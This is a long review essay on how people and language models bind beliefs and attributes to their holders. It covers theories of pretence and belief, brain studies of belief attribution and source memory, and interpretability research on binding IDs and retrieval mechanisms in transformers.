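The psychologist Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, approached the problem through pretend play. A toddler sees their mother talking into a banana. If the child stored this scene in the same way as one with a real telephone, they would end up with "funny ideas about either bananas or mother or both". A child's own pretending could also confuse them. If a child pretended that a shell was a cup and recorded this by linking the concept *cup* to the shell, the concept would then cover shells as well. The child could never play the game again, because they would believe the shell really was a cup. Leslie called this representational abuse.

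Leslie's solution was a process he called decoupling. The mind copies an ordinary representation, such as "this is a banana", and puts the copy inside the mental equivalent of quotation marks. The copy loses the original's normal effects, so the child can change it to "this banana is a telephone" while still knowing that the thing is a banana. The complete record combines an agent, a relation and the quoted expression, as in mother PRETEND "this banana is a telephone". These are the holder, attitude and content of a belief report. In a later version, Leslie (1994) also separated the real object from what the agent makes of it. The cup example would then be written as Anna BELIEVES (of) the cup (that) "it is blue".

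Leslie's main argument for linking pretence to belief was that three logical properties of belief reports each match a form of pretence. "Anna believes the cup is blue" does not imply that the cup is blue. "Anna believes the king of France owns the cup" does not imply that France has a king. Anna may also believe that the cup Ben bought is blue without believing that the cup on the shelf is blue, even if they are the same cup. Similarly, a child can pretend that a doll's clean face is dirty, that there is a spoon where there is none, or that one object is another. Leslie thought the match was too close to be a coincidence and concluded that one mechanism underlies both abilities.

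Children also reason inside the quotation marks. A child who pretends that an empty cup contains tea, and then turns it over, can work out that the table is wet in the pretence. The child needs only ordinary knowledge of liquids and a rule that whatever follows from a quoted premise stays in quotation marks. Without the rule, the child would conclude that the table really was wet.

The format can fail in several ways. If the quotation marks disappear, "the cup is blue" is treated as a fact, which is the abuse Leslie was worried about. If the wrong agent fills the first position, Anna's belief is attributed to Ben. If the relation changes, something Anna pretended is treated as something she believes.

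Nesting puts one such record inside another, as in Ben BELIEVES "Anna BELIEVES 'the cup is blue'". Leslie points out that the inner "believes" is then part of what one is thinking about, so one needs a concept of belief and not just beliefs. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare this ability to a small programming language with constructs such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks" that nest to any depth. A single Bayesian network (a fixed diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them) can't do this, because each new person or level of belief needs new variables. Chandra and colleagues also consider a reduced language for a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. Such a child would get Anna's false belief wrong because the language can't express it, without confusing it with anyone else's belief.

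### Belief boxes

Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, start from a view that many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept, that the mind has a Belief Box and a Desire Box. Each box is a set of mental states with similar causes and effects, and need not correspond to a single place in the brain. Someone believes that the cup is red if their Belief Box contains a representation with that content. Nichols and Stich add a Possible World Box, which holds descriptions of how things would be under some assumption that the person may neither believe nor want to be true.

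Pretending starts with a premise, such as that a banana is a telephone. To develop the premise, the mind copies everything the person believes into the Possible World Box. Many of these beliefs contradict the premise, so a mechanism that Nichols and Stich call the UpDater removes or changes them. The UpDater also revises the person's real beliefs when they learn something new. A Script Elaborator then invents details that the premise and the person's beliefs leave open. In one of Nichols and Stich's sessions with college students, a woman who was pretending to order dinner told the waiter that she was allergic to pepper, and later said she had made that up. The pretence enters the Belief Box only as conditionals of the form "if this were a telephone, then…".

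Stich and Tarzia (2015) acknowledge in *The pretense debate* that Leslie's quotation marks and this extra box serve the same function. The dispute is over whether a child who joins in the banana game must represent their mother as being in a mental state. Leslie thought so. On Nichols and Stich's account, the child only needs to see that the mother is behaving in a way that would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie replied that this description covers behaviour that is not pretence and misses much pretence. Stich and Tarzia found the criticism persuasive and proposed a new account, although they still deny that the child needs a concept of mental states.

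The dispute matters for binding because quarantining a thought keeps it out of one's own beliefs without recording whose thought it is. Nichols and Stich suspect that people also use the Possible World Box for planning, hypothetical reasoning and thinking about other minds. If so, something has to record that one scenario in the box is Anna's and another is Ben's. Leslie's format has a slot for the agent. The Possible World Box needs an equivalent, such as a belief in the Belief Box about what Anna believes.

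When applied to Anna, the copying procedure should also produce more egocentric errors than altercentric ones. It starts with one's own beliefs and removes those Anna would not share. If the UpDater misses one, that belief is wrongly attributed to Anna, which is an egocentric error. An altercentric error requires content to move from the model of Anna into one's own beliefs, for instance because a conditional loses its "if". The quarantine is imperfect even when the procedure works, since imagined danger can cause real fear. Nichols and Stich quote a four-year-old who refused to pretend that a monster was coming because it was "too scary".

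### Mental spaces

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier developed a related idea in *Mental Spaces* (1985). Phrases such as "Anna thinks", "in the painting" or "if Ben had stayed" open a temporary space in the listener's mind, separate from the base space that represents reality. Connectors link each thing in the new space to its counterpart in the base. The cup in Anna's space can be blue while its counterpart in the base is red, without contradiction. Spaces can open inside other spaces, so the theory also covers nesting.

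The theory is especially useful for explaining sentences that mix two spaces. "Anna thinks the red cup is blue" sounds as if it attributes a contradiction to her, but it makes sense if "red" is the speaker's description and "blue" is what Anna believes. Similarly, someone who says "Anna is looking for the red cup" may have mistakenly attributed their own knowledge to her, or may simply be telling the listener which cup it is. An experimenter who scores such answers needs to distinguish between the two.

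In Fauconnier's theory, too, one's own view is the default, because a new space inherits whatever the base contains unless something blocks it. When separation fails, a property should appear in the wrong space, or a connector should link the wrong counterparts, so that Anna's belief about one cup becomes a belief about another. But the theory is about how people interpret language, and it does not cover how a brain or network might build spaces or how often their separation should fail.

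### Barnden on attitudes in neural networks

In *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes*, the computer scientist Barnden took up the problem for connectionist systems, the neural networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s. He was surprised that the debate between supporters of networks and supporters of symbolic programs had paid so little attention to beliefs and desires.

In one of Barnden's examples, a network receives the sentence "All the communists in the town are atheists". If it took this in by building a module that outputs "atheist" for every communist in the town, it would be adopting the claim, and the speaker may be wrong. Barnden insists that the claim must not affect the network's own reasoning "even momentarily". The network needs a pattern of activity that stands for the claim, which it can attribute to the speaker and later discard. Similarly, a network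 that learned Anna's belief that the cup is blue by changing its weights would have no simple way to represent it as only her belief.

Barnden also asked how a system should reason about what someone else would conclude. If John believes that Sally is a chess champion and that all chess champions are clever, he probably believes that Sally is clever. The easy method is to remove the words "John believes that", reason with the bare statements as if they were the system's own beliefs, and put the words back on the conclusion. The system then needs no separate rules for John's thoughts, but it has to keep track of whose beliefs it is reasoning with. If it loses track, it will adopt as its own the belief that Sally is clever.

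This method is difficult for networks that compress a whole statement into one pattern. The pattern for "John intends George to believe that Sally is a chess champion" is only weakly similar to the pattern for "Sally is a chess champion", so a network trained on the second may not draw the right conclusions from the first. Barnden's system, Conposit, stored "John believes x" and the content of x separately, with a link between them. If a system of this kind lost the link, it would still have the content of the belief but no record of who held it, much like the hypothetical model that represents what Anna thinks and answers "blue" when asked about the cup.

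Barnden's last problem was strange beliefs. Suppose Micky believes that bananas can speak. Networks tend to adjust concepts to fit each other, which might make the banana in this belief more like a person. Barnden thought a listener usually has no need to make sense of Micky's belief, and suggested that a good network should be able to turn the adjustment off. Otherwise, the network might make an odd belief more ordinary and so misrepresent what Micky believes, even if it attributed the belief to the right person. The chapter describes problems and some possible remedies but reports no experiments.

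### Attitudes and roles in the brain

Bernhard (2017), in *Believing, Desiring, or Just Thinking About*, looked for the attitude and the content separately, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The contents were simple statements about where an object was, such as "the dog is in the upper right corner". People believed a statement, wanted it to be true, or merely thought about it. Activity was higher in the right posterior parietal cortex when they believed it, in several regions including the left medial prefrontal cortex when they wanted it to be true, and in the right inferior frontal gyrus when they merely thought about it.

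Bernhard could also decode which object a statement was about from activity in the right parahippocampal gyrus, whatever the person's attitude to the statement. We would expect this if the brain stored the content in one form and recorded the attitude elsewhere, as in Leslie's format. But in other regions, the attitude affected how well the object could be decoded. A search for the link between attitude and content produced only small correlations between attitude-related activity and information about the object. Decoding "dog" also doesn't show that the brain represents "the dog is in the upper right corner", because it could represent the object and the location without connecting them.

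*Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, a follow-up by Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), used a shell game with 70 participants to test two old ideas about belief. In what they call the Cartesian view, people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. In the Spinozan view, people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and doubting it takes a further step. The right inferior frontal gyrus was more active when participants thought about a hidden state without believing it, whether or not they wanted it to be true. Bernhard and colleagues interpret this activity as the further step, a form of inhibition. If they are right, considering an idea without believing it takes effort, and people who are tired or distracted should tend to believe the ideas they consider.

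Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had reported such an effect in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990). Their participants read invented definitions, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a second task interrupted them, they correctly identified only 35% of the false definitions, compared with 55% otherwise, while their memory for the true ones did not suffer. But Hasson and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that this asymmetry disappeared when learning that a statement was false told people something useful. The brain evidence also has other possible explanations, because the right inferior frontal gyrus is active in many demanding tasks, and entertaining an idea one does not believe may simply be harder.

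All of these attitudes belonged to the person in the scanner. Research on simpler relations offers a starting point for studying how the brain assigns things to different people. In *An Architecture for Encoding Sentence Meaning in Left Mid-Superior Temporal Cortex* (2015), Frankland and Greene compared sentences made of the same words, such as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog". Activity in part of the left temporal lobe distinguished them. Neighbouring areas carried information about who did the chasing and who was chased, rather like separate registers for the two roles. The same researchers later found that a region at the front of the brain represented more specific combinations, such as the woman as chaser. So the brain may use both reusable roles and units for particular combinations, which theorists usually present as rival solutions. Believing is a harder case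 than chasing, because understanding a sentence about someone's belief also requires keeping that belief separate from what one takes to be true.

### Other people's beliefs in the brain

To isolate belief attribution, researchers often compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* gives a typical pair. In the first, Julia sees an ice cream van set off for the lake but doesn't see it turn towards the town hall, and participants have to say where she will look for it. In the second, she photographs the van by a pond, the van moves to the market place, and participants have to say where it is in the picture. Both stories require participants to keep in mind something about the van that is no longer true, but only in the first does a character believe it.

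The belief stories produce more activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area on each side of the brain above and behind the ear. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues have argued that the right TPJ is specialised for thinking about other people's thoughts. But the same area also responds when something unexpected redirects a person's attention, such as a target appearing on the right after an arrow pointed left. Reasoning about a false belief may also require people to redirect attention from the facts. When researchers gave the same people both kinds of task, the region active for beliefs also responded to misleading arrows.

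Scholz and colleagues repeated the comparison at higher resolution in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind and Exogenous Attention* (2009). The two peaks of activity were 6 to 10 millimetres apart, with little overlap. In another experiment, the right TPJ responded more to stories about mental events than physical ones, whether the events were expected or surprising, so surprise does not explain its response to beliefs. On balance, part of the right TPJ seems to respond preferentially to thoughts, but it doesn't work alone. *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* pooled many imaging experiments and found that representing others' beliefs consistently engaged the TPJ on both sides, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) and the precuneus, further back. The left TPJ and precuneus each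 appeared in 26 experiments. A preferential response to thoughts also does not explain how the brain attaches a particular thought to a particular person.

Recordings from single neurons address that question more directly. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of patients who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes. The patients listened to short stories in which, for example, someone moved an object while another person was away, and then answered questions about that person's belief. Some neurons carried information about what the other person believed and whether the belief was true, and some distinguished the other person's belief from the patient's own. Patients answered more accurately when this information was easier to decode.

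The team later corrected the reported recording sites, which lay further back and to the side than first estimated. The sites were near or outside the areas that imaging studies associate with other people's beliefs, and some of the recorded neurons carried non-social information. The result therefore shows that such neurons exist, but not that they form a dedicated system. The recordings are also correlational, since nobody changed the neurons' activity to see whether the answers changed.

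A more basic gap is that most research has been about how we understand one other person, as Özdem, Brass and colleagues (2019) observe in *The neural representation of mental beliefs held by two agents*. A story with a single absent character can show whether people confuse that character's beliefs with their own, but not whether they swap the beliefs of two characters, such as Anna and Ben.

### When people attribute their own knowledge to others

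Young children's mistakes in false-belief tasks are the standard example of egocentric error. In an experiment by Perner and colleagues that Leslie describes, three-year-olds saw a Smarties packet, said it contained Smarties, and then found a pencil inside. Most could report what they had first thought, but nearly half said a friend who saw the closed packet would think it held a pencil.

Leslie's explanation was that the children could represent a false belief, since they remembered their own, but had trouble inferring which belief the friend would form from seeing the packet. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter that fits this explanation less well. Three-year-olds remembered perfectly what they had pretended, but most could not report their own earlier false beliefs, even though remembering one's own belief requires no inference about another person. The children's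 memory for pretence does suggest that they can store a content without accepting it. Neither experiment gives a reason to think that the children had stored the friend's belief and attached it to the wrong person, and they may never have worked out what the friend believed.

Adults show a weaker form of the error, known as the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom tested it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007) with a story about Vicki, who leaves her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves it to another container and rearranges the containers. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each one. Those who knew the violin was now in the red container gave that container a 34% chance, while those who knew only that it had moved gave it 23%. The effect appeared only when the red container stood where the blue one had been,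 which made it plausible that Vicki would look there. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven larger experiments in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014) and estimated that the true effect is less than half the original size.

One explanation is that people fail to inhibit what they know. *Seeing It My Way* (Samson and colleagues, 2005) describes a patient with right frontal lobe damage who usually failed false-belief tasks when he knew where the object really was, but did well when he did not. Evidently he could work out another person's belief and keep it in mind when no knowledge of his own competed with it. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (*Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, 2021) used fMRI to study healthy volunteers who had private information that they should use for their own decisions but ignore when predicting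 someone else's. The medial frontal cortex appeared to be important for switching between the two.

The patient's results are also compatible with leakage in a tensor grid, because the cup's actual colour can't leak into Anna's belief if the network has no record of it. If leakage is the cause, Anna's belief should also contaminate answers about the cup's actual colour, whereas a person who cannot suppress their own knowledge should still report that colour correctly.

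A third explanation, which requires neither leakage nor inhibition, is that people wrongly infer what others know from a feeling of ease. Birch and colleagues found in *A "Curse of Knowledge" in the Absence of Knowledge?* (2017) that people overestimated how many of their peers would know an answer when the question merely felt familiar, even if they did not know the answer themselves. They had no knowledge to suppress or misattribute, so the feeling of familiarity seems to have misled them.

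### When other people's views interfere with one's own

*Seeing It Their Way* (2010), by Samson and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence for the opposite influence. Participants saw a room with discs on its walls and a human figure facing one wall. They had to say how many discs they themselves could see. If the figure could see fewer, they were slower and made more errors, although its view was irrelevant to the task. Samson and colleagues took this to mean that people quickly and involuntarily compute what others see.

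In *Avatars and Arrows* (2014), Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found a similar effect, which suggests that the figure just directs attention to one wall. Later experiments blocked the figure's view to separate the two explanations. Furlanetto and colleagues (2016) gave the figure goggles that participants knew were either clear or opaque, and reported interference only when the figure could see. Conway and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test and found interference in both cases. The slowing is therefore well established, but it is still unclear whether it has anything to do with minds. The task also tests what someone sees rather than what they believe, and people nearly always give the right number. A slower correct answer suggests that two numbers compete during the response, which can happen even if each number is attached to the right viewpoint.

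In *The Social Sense* (2010), Kovács and colleagues tested whether a character's beliefs affect how viewers respond. Adults watched films in which a cartoon character saw a ball roll behind a screen. The character then left, and in some films the ball moved afterward. When the screen dropped, the adults pressed a button if they saw the ball. They responded faster if they had expected the ball to be there, and also if only the character had. Kovács and colleagues reported a related effect in seven-month-old infants, who looked longer when the ball was unexpectedly missing.

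In *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* (2015), Phillips and colleagues reproduced the adult pattern, then traced it to an attention check that required participants to press a key when the character left. The key press came at different times in different films, which could explain the differences in response speed. When Phillips and colleagues made the timing equal, the effect disappeared. However, El Kaddouri and colleagues (2020) found the pattern again in a version without the key press, so the question remains open.

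Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, scanned people during a task of this kind. The task engaged the right TPJ and medial prefrontal cortex even though nobody had asked participants to think about the character's beliefs. The right TPJ responded to the character's false belief that an object was present but not to a false belief that it was absent. A general system for binding any content to any holder should not have this limitation, so if people do track beliefs automatically, they may use something simpler. Participants in both experiments responded faster to a ball that was really there, but they did not come to believe what the character believed.

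### Remembering the content and forgetting the source

People sometimes adopt someone else's claim as their own knowledge, and the clearest examples come from memory research. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the main theory in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They argued that a memory usually has no label naming its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities, such as how much visual detail it has, what else they remember from the occasion, and whether they recall the effort of thinking it up. They can therefore mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one, or something Anna said for something they saw.

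One result is unintentional plagiarism. In *Cryptomnesia* (1989), Brown and Murphy asked groups of people to take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. When participants later had to recall their own answers or produce new ones, between 3% and 9% of their responses were other people's. They remembered the content but attributed it to themselves.

Swaps between two other people are easier to find here than in research on false beliefs. In *Categorical and Contextual Bases of Person Memory and Stereotyping* (1978), Taylor and colleagues had participants follow a discussion among three Black men and three white men, then match statements to speakers. Participants confused men of the same race more often than men of different races, even after a correction for each speaker having two possible same-race confusions and three different-race ones. A tensor grid would also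 mix up similar holders, but a participant who remembers only that a white man made the remark, and guesses which one, would make the same errors.

Batchelder and Riefer (1990) proposed a simple model that makes this point precise. Suppose a person has heard statements from Anna and Ben. Let D be the probability that they recognise one of Anna's statements, d the probability that they also remember who made it, and g the probability that they guess Ben if they don't remember. The probability that they recognise the statement and attribute it to Ben is then

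D × (1 − d) × g.

If D is 0.9, d is 0.6 and g is 0.5, this comes to 0.18. The person attributes almost a fifth of Anna's statements to Ben, although their memory contains no link between Ben and anything Anna said. An error rate alone therefore can't distinguish a wrong binding from a missing one. Confidence might help, since people should be less sure of a guess than of a link they retrieve.

Whether people correctly report the source of a memory can depend as much on how they are asked as on what they have stored. In *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989), Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture of an office and then had them read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. When the test asked only whether an object had been in the picture, people often said yes to objects they had merely read about. When it asked instead whether they had seen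 the object, read about it, or both, this effect disappeared. They had kept enough information about the source to answer correctly, but did not use it until the question asked about the source.

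## How language models tie names to attributes

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can usually answer the question "What does Ann love?" Ann's name doesn't determine the answer, so the model has to bind pie to her as it reads. This binding is easier than tracking what Ann believes, because no one in the sentence has a false belief.

Unlike the networks that add everything into one pattern, the model has separate activations at each position, so "jam" and "pie" don't merge. The difficulty is getting from "Ann" in the question to the right earlier position.

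### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the two members of a pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. Pete and jam get the first tag, and Ann and pie get the second. Each tag is a vector that the model adds to the word's own vector:

activation at "Ann" = Ann + second name tag

activation at "pie" = pie + second attribute tag

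The name tag and the attribute tag can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match. To answer a question about Ann, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches her name tag.

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model, Meta's LLaMA 30B, had to name the city each person lived in. They averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first. This cancels out the information about particular countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags.

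Before the swap, the model matched people to the right city at least 99% of the time. Afterwards it did so at most 3% of the time, almost always giving the other person's city instead. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both sets, which restored the original pairs, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size made almost no difference.

This tagging scheme most resembles synchronous firing among the classical schemes, except that a name and its attribute share a tag instead of firing at the same time. Unlike synchronous firing, the tags remain available later, because attention can read them from any later position. They also work somewhat like pointers, since the tag on a name leads to the attribute without describing it.

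Feng and Steinhardt next replaced the tags with other vectors. Mixtures of real tags worked as new tags, as long as the two pairs got sufficiently different ones. When the two tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance. The confusion therefore comes from similarity between the tags rather than between the people, as one would expect if the tags act as pointers.

The tags also carry over between tasks. In texts with three people, where chance is 33%, the model scored 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and about 30% with random vectors. It scored only 47% with tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

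### Tags that encode order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui investigated what the tags consist of. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven items in labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. In the middle-layer activations at the box labels, they found a direction along which the values rise from the first box to the last. They called a box's position along this direction its ordering ID.

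Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". An extra step sometimes repeated or skipped an answer, because each place in the list covers a range of values.

This seems to conflict with one of Feng and Steinhardt's results. They altered the model's information about each name's position in the text, and its answers hardly changed. The two findings are compatible if the model numbers the pairs as it processes the text and then uses those numbers to answer. Changing the position information after that would not change the numbers. An ordering ID also differs from a position in the text, because filler words push a name further along without changing its place in the list.

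### Three ways to find the answer

With two or three pairs, order explains the model's answers well. To see whether this holds for longer lists, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They compared order with two other ways of finding an answer, using pairs of texts like these:

- First text: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
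- Second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers copied the model's activations at the end of the second text into its run on the first text, just before it retrieved its answer. They could then tell from the new answer what the copied activations contained.

| Mechanism | What the activations contain | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
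| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing that changes the answer | tea |

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" Attention only covers earlier text, so when the model processes "Ann" it has not yet read "pie" and can't record it there. It can, however, copy a pointer to "Ann" to the position of "pie" and retrieve the pointer from there when it processes the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that this was a pointer rather than the answer itself by changing the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first. Copying the activations did not make the model output "cod", but copying them from one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

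In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the right position. The positional signal was less precise there, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms partly made up for this. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer came at the end of its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came at the beginning.

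Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula. The score for the answer in group *i* is

score(*i*) = w_pos × N(*i*; P, σ²) + w_lex × [*i* = L] + w_ref × [*i* = R],

where P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms select, N is a bell curve around P, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on P and is largest in the middle of the list. With a width of half a place, the group next to P gets exp(−2), or 14%, of the positional score that P gets. With a width of three places, it gets exp(−1/18), or 95%, so the positional score hardly distinguishes the two.

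The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A purely positional account scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for assuming that every group is equally likely. These figures come from experiments designed to make the mechanisms conflict. In an unaltered text, the mechanisms all select the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer those two selected.

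Each mechanism has a classical counterpart. Lexical retrieval works like unbinding, because it uses Ann's representation to find what goes with her. Positional retrieval works like a row of registers, except that the boundaries between registers blur in the middle of the row. Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer. Trained models use these solutions together, although theorists presented them as competing.

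The mixture also depends on the model's design. Attention on its own takes little account of word order, so designers add positional information, most often with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 13 models that apply RoPE the same way in every layer with nine newer ones that vary it between layers. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism did in each of the nine newer ones. The positional share ranged from 22% in Gemma 4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B.

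These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that differed only in whether the layers that attend to the whole text used RoPE. Removing it from those layers cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. The models without it were better at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at telling similar items apart. The earlier emphasis on order therefore partly reflects which models researchers had studied.

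### A grid of people and relations

Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Tagging both Austin and Berlin as Jose's does not show which one he lives in. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that the activations at the city names form a grid. One direction encodes the person, numbered in order of introduction, and another encodes the relation. "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation, so it lies in cell (2, 2).

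Researchers tested whether models use the grid by asking questions such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the model must work out the relation from the example. When they moved the activation for "Berlin" around the grid, the model favoured "Berlin" most strongly while the activation was inside its own cell, and less as it moved away. Shifting the relation index of the example city moved the model's output towards the answer for the next relation. Shifting activations in random directions had little or no effect.

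The grid looks like Smolensky's tensor product but is much more compact, because two coordinates are enough to identify any cell, however many combinations there are. As a result, neighbouring cells should be easier to confuse.

Relations with similar meanings lie close together. In sentences where Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, coach and editor formed one cluster, and guard and student formed another. If models handle belief reports the same way, they might confuse "Anna believes" with "Anna suspects" more easily than with "Anna dislikes", but Dai and colleagues did not test this.

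The grid also seems to record bindings, not just associations. In one test, the text implied that a nurse was male and a chief executive was female. Reading the person's index from the activation at "female" gave the correct result 94% of the time, compared with 95% when the text fitted the stereotype.

### Do errors rise with load and similarity?

All the classical schemes predict more errors as the number of pairs grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured this in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, using lists that assign a task to each name. They defined a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which its recall falls to halfway between its single-pair level and chance. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew in proportion to size to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8.

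In a wider comparison with a coarser measure, training mattered more than size. Capacity in the Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Median capacity was 3 pairs for models with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. Recall declined gradually, as it would if pairs were stored in tensor grids or compressed vectors, although the curve that Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted assumes a smooth decline. With eight pairs, placing 256 irrelevant tokens between the list and the question cut median recall from 54% to 20%.

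Larger models are affected too. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on texts in which earlier information interferes with the information being asked about. Each time the amount of interfering information doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points, with no sign of levelling off.

When models err, they mostly pick something that is in the text. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) examined about 15,000 errors from 54 models that had read a series of values for the same item. Less than 1% of the errors were values that never appeared in the series. Errors in which a model picks the wrong value from the text resemble the swaps that psychologists find in human memory. But when later values interfered with an earlier one, about half the errors were failures to return any value, which none of the classical schemes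 specifically predicts.

The evidence on similarity fits tensor products less well. If the contents of similar holders get mixed together, overlap between the names' vectors should predict mistakes. In seven models, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a name's place in the list predicted errors with a score between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap improved the score by less than 0.005. The wrong answer came from the most similar name in 12% to 19% of failures, compared with 20% expected by chance. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse similar tags, since two similar names can have very different tags.

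The two groups report different patterns of wrong answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that answers clustered around the position they had copied in, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha found that models in unaltered runs gave the neighbouring item no more often than chance. The results may not be comparable, because Gur-Arieh's group created conflicts between mechanisms, while Ravulapalli and Chadha put irrelevant text before the question.

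Error rates also can't show whether the model failed to store a pair or failed to find it. Suppose a model retains a pair with probability *s*, finds it with probability *a* if it was retained, and otherwise guesses. If guessing succeeds with probability *b*, recall is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s* × *a*.

With *b* = 0.04, 52% recall means *s* × *a* = 0.5. The model may have lost half the pairs, or kept all of them but failed to retrieve half. The same ambiguity affects human memory for who said what.

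*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) argues that the limit must arise at retrieval, since the whole text remains available to attention. The model may attend to the wrong place, or it may attend to the right place but have trouble separating the answer from competing content. If such interference is the cause, the model should attend to the right place even when its answer is wrong, and removing the competing content should help more than sharpening attention. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found some sign of competing content, as the activations at one object's name revealed another object's colours almost as well as its own.

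### Binding in images

Models that process both images and text show the binding problem in a form closer to the original. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) traced these models' difficulties with scenes of several objects to the way the models represent features. A model that uses one representation of "red" for every red thing can describe combinations it has never seen, but it has to keep track of which thing is red.

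Vision language models show evidence of the interference that tensor products predict. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found, in three models of different designs, that errors increased with the interference between the vectors for the concepts involved. The results may differ from those for text partly because some image models compress the whole picture into a single summary vector, so several pairs must again fit into one pattern. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), this summary contains less than half of the information about which features belong together.

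Other parts of these models keep objects separate. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) identified tags that are based on an object's location in the image and work like binding IDs. Some attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) compute the object's location, and others use it to retrieve the object's features. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the ordering information comes mainly from the part of the model that processes the image, though some also comes from the language part. Strengthening this information corrected binding failures in natural images, so at least some of the failures came from weak tags.

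Dealing with objects one at a time also helps. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied models that learn to write down each object's coordinates before answering, and found that this training produces an internal search routine. They compare this routine with human vision, in which attention supposedly binds features one object at a time, though the evidence for that is mixed.

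### When the facts change

Anna's belief about the cup is false because the cup changed colour after she left, so a model following the story has to handle updates as well as fixed pairs. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models keep a running record of the situation and revise it after every event. They used stories about objects that someone puts into boxes, moves or removes, and trained probes on the activations just before the answer. In CodeLlama 13B, probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time. The model evidently gathered the information it needed once it had the question, instead of keeping a record of all the boxes.

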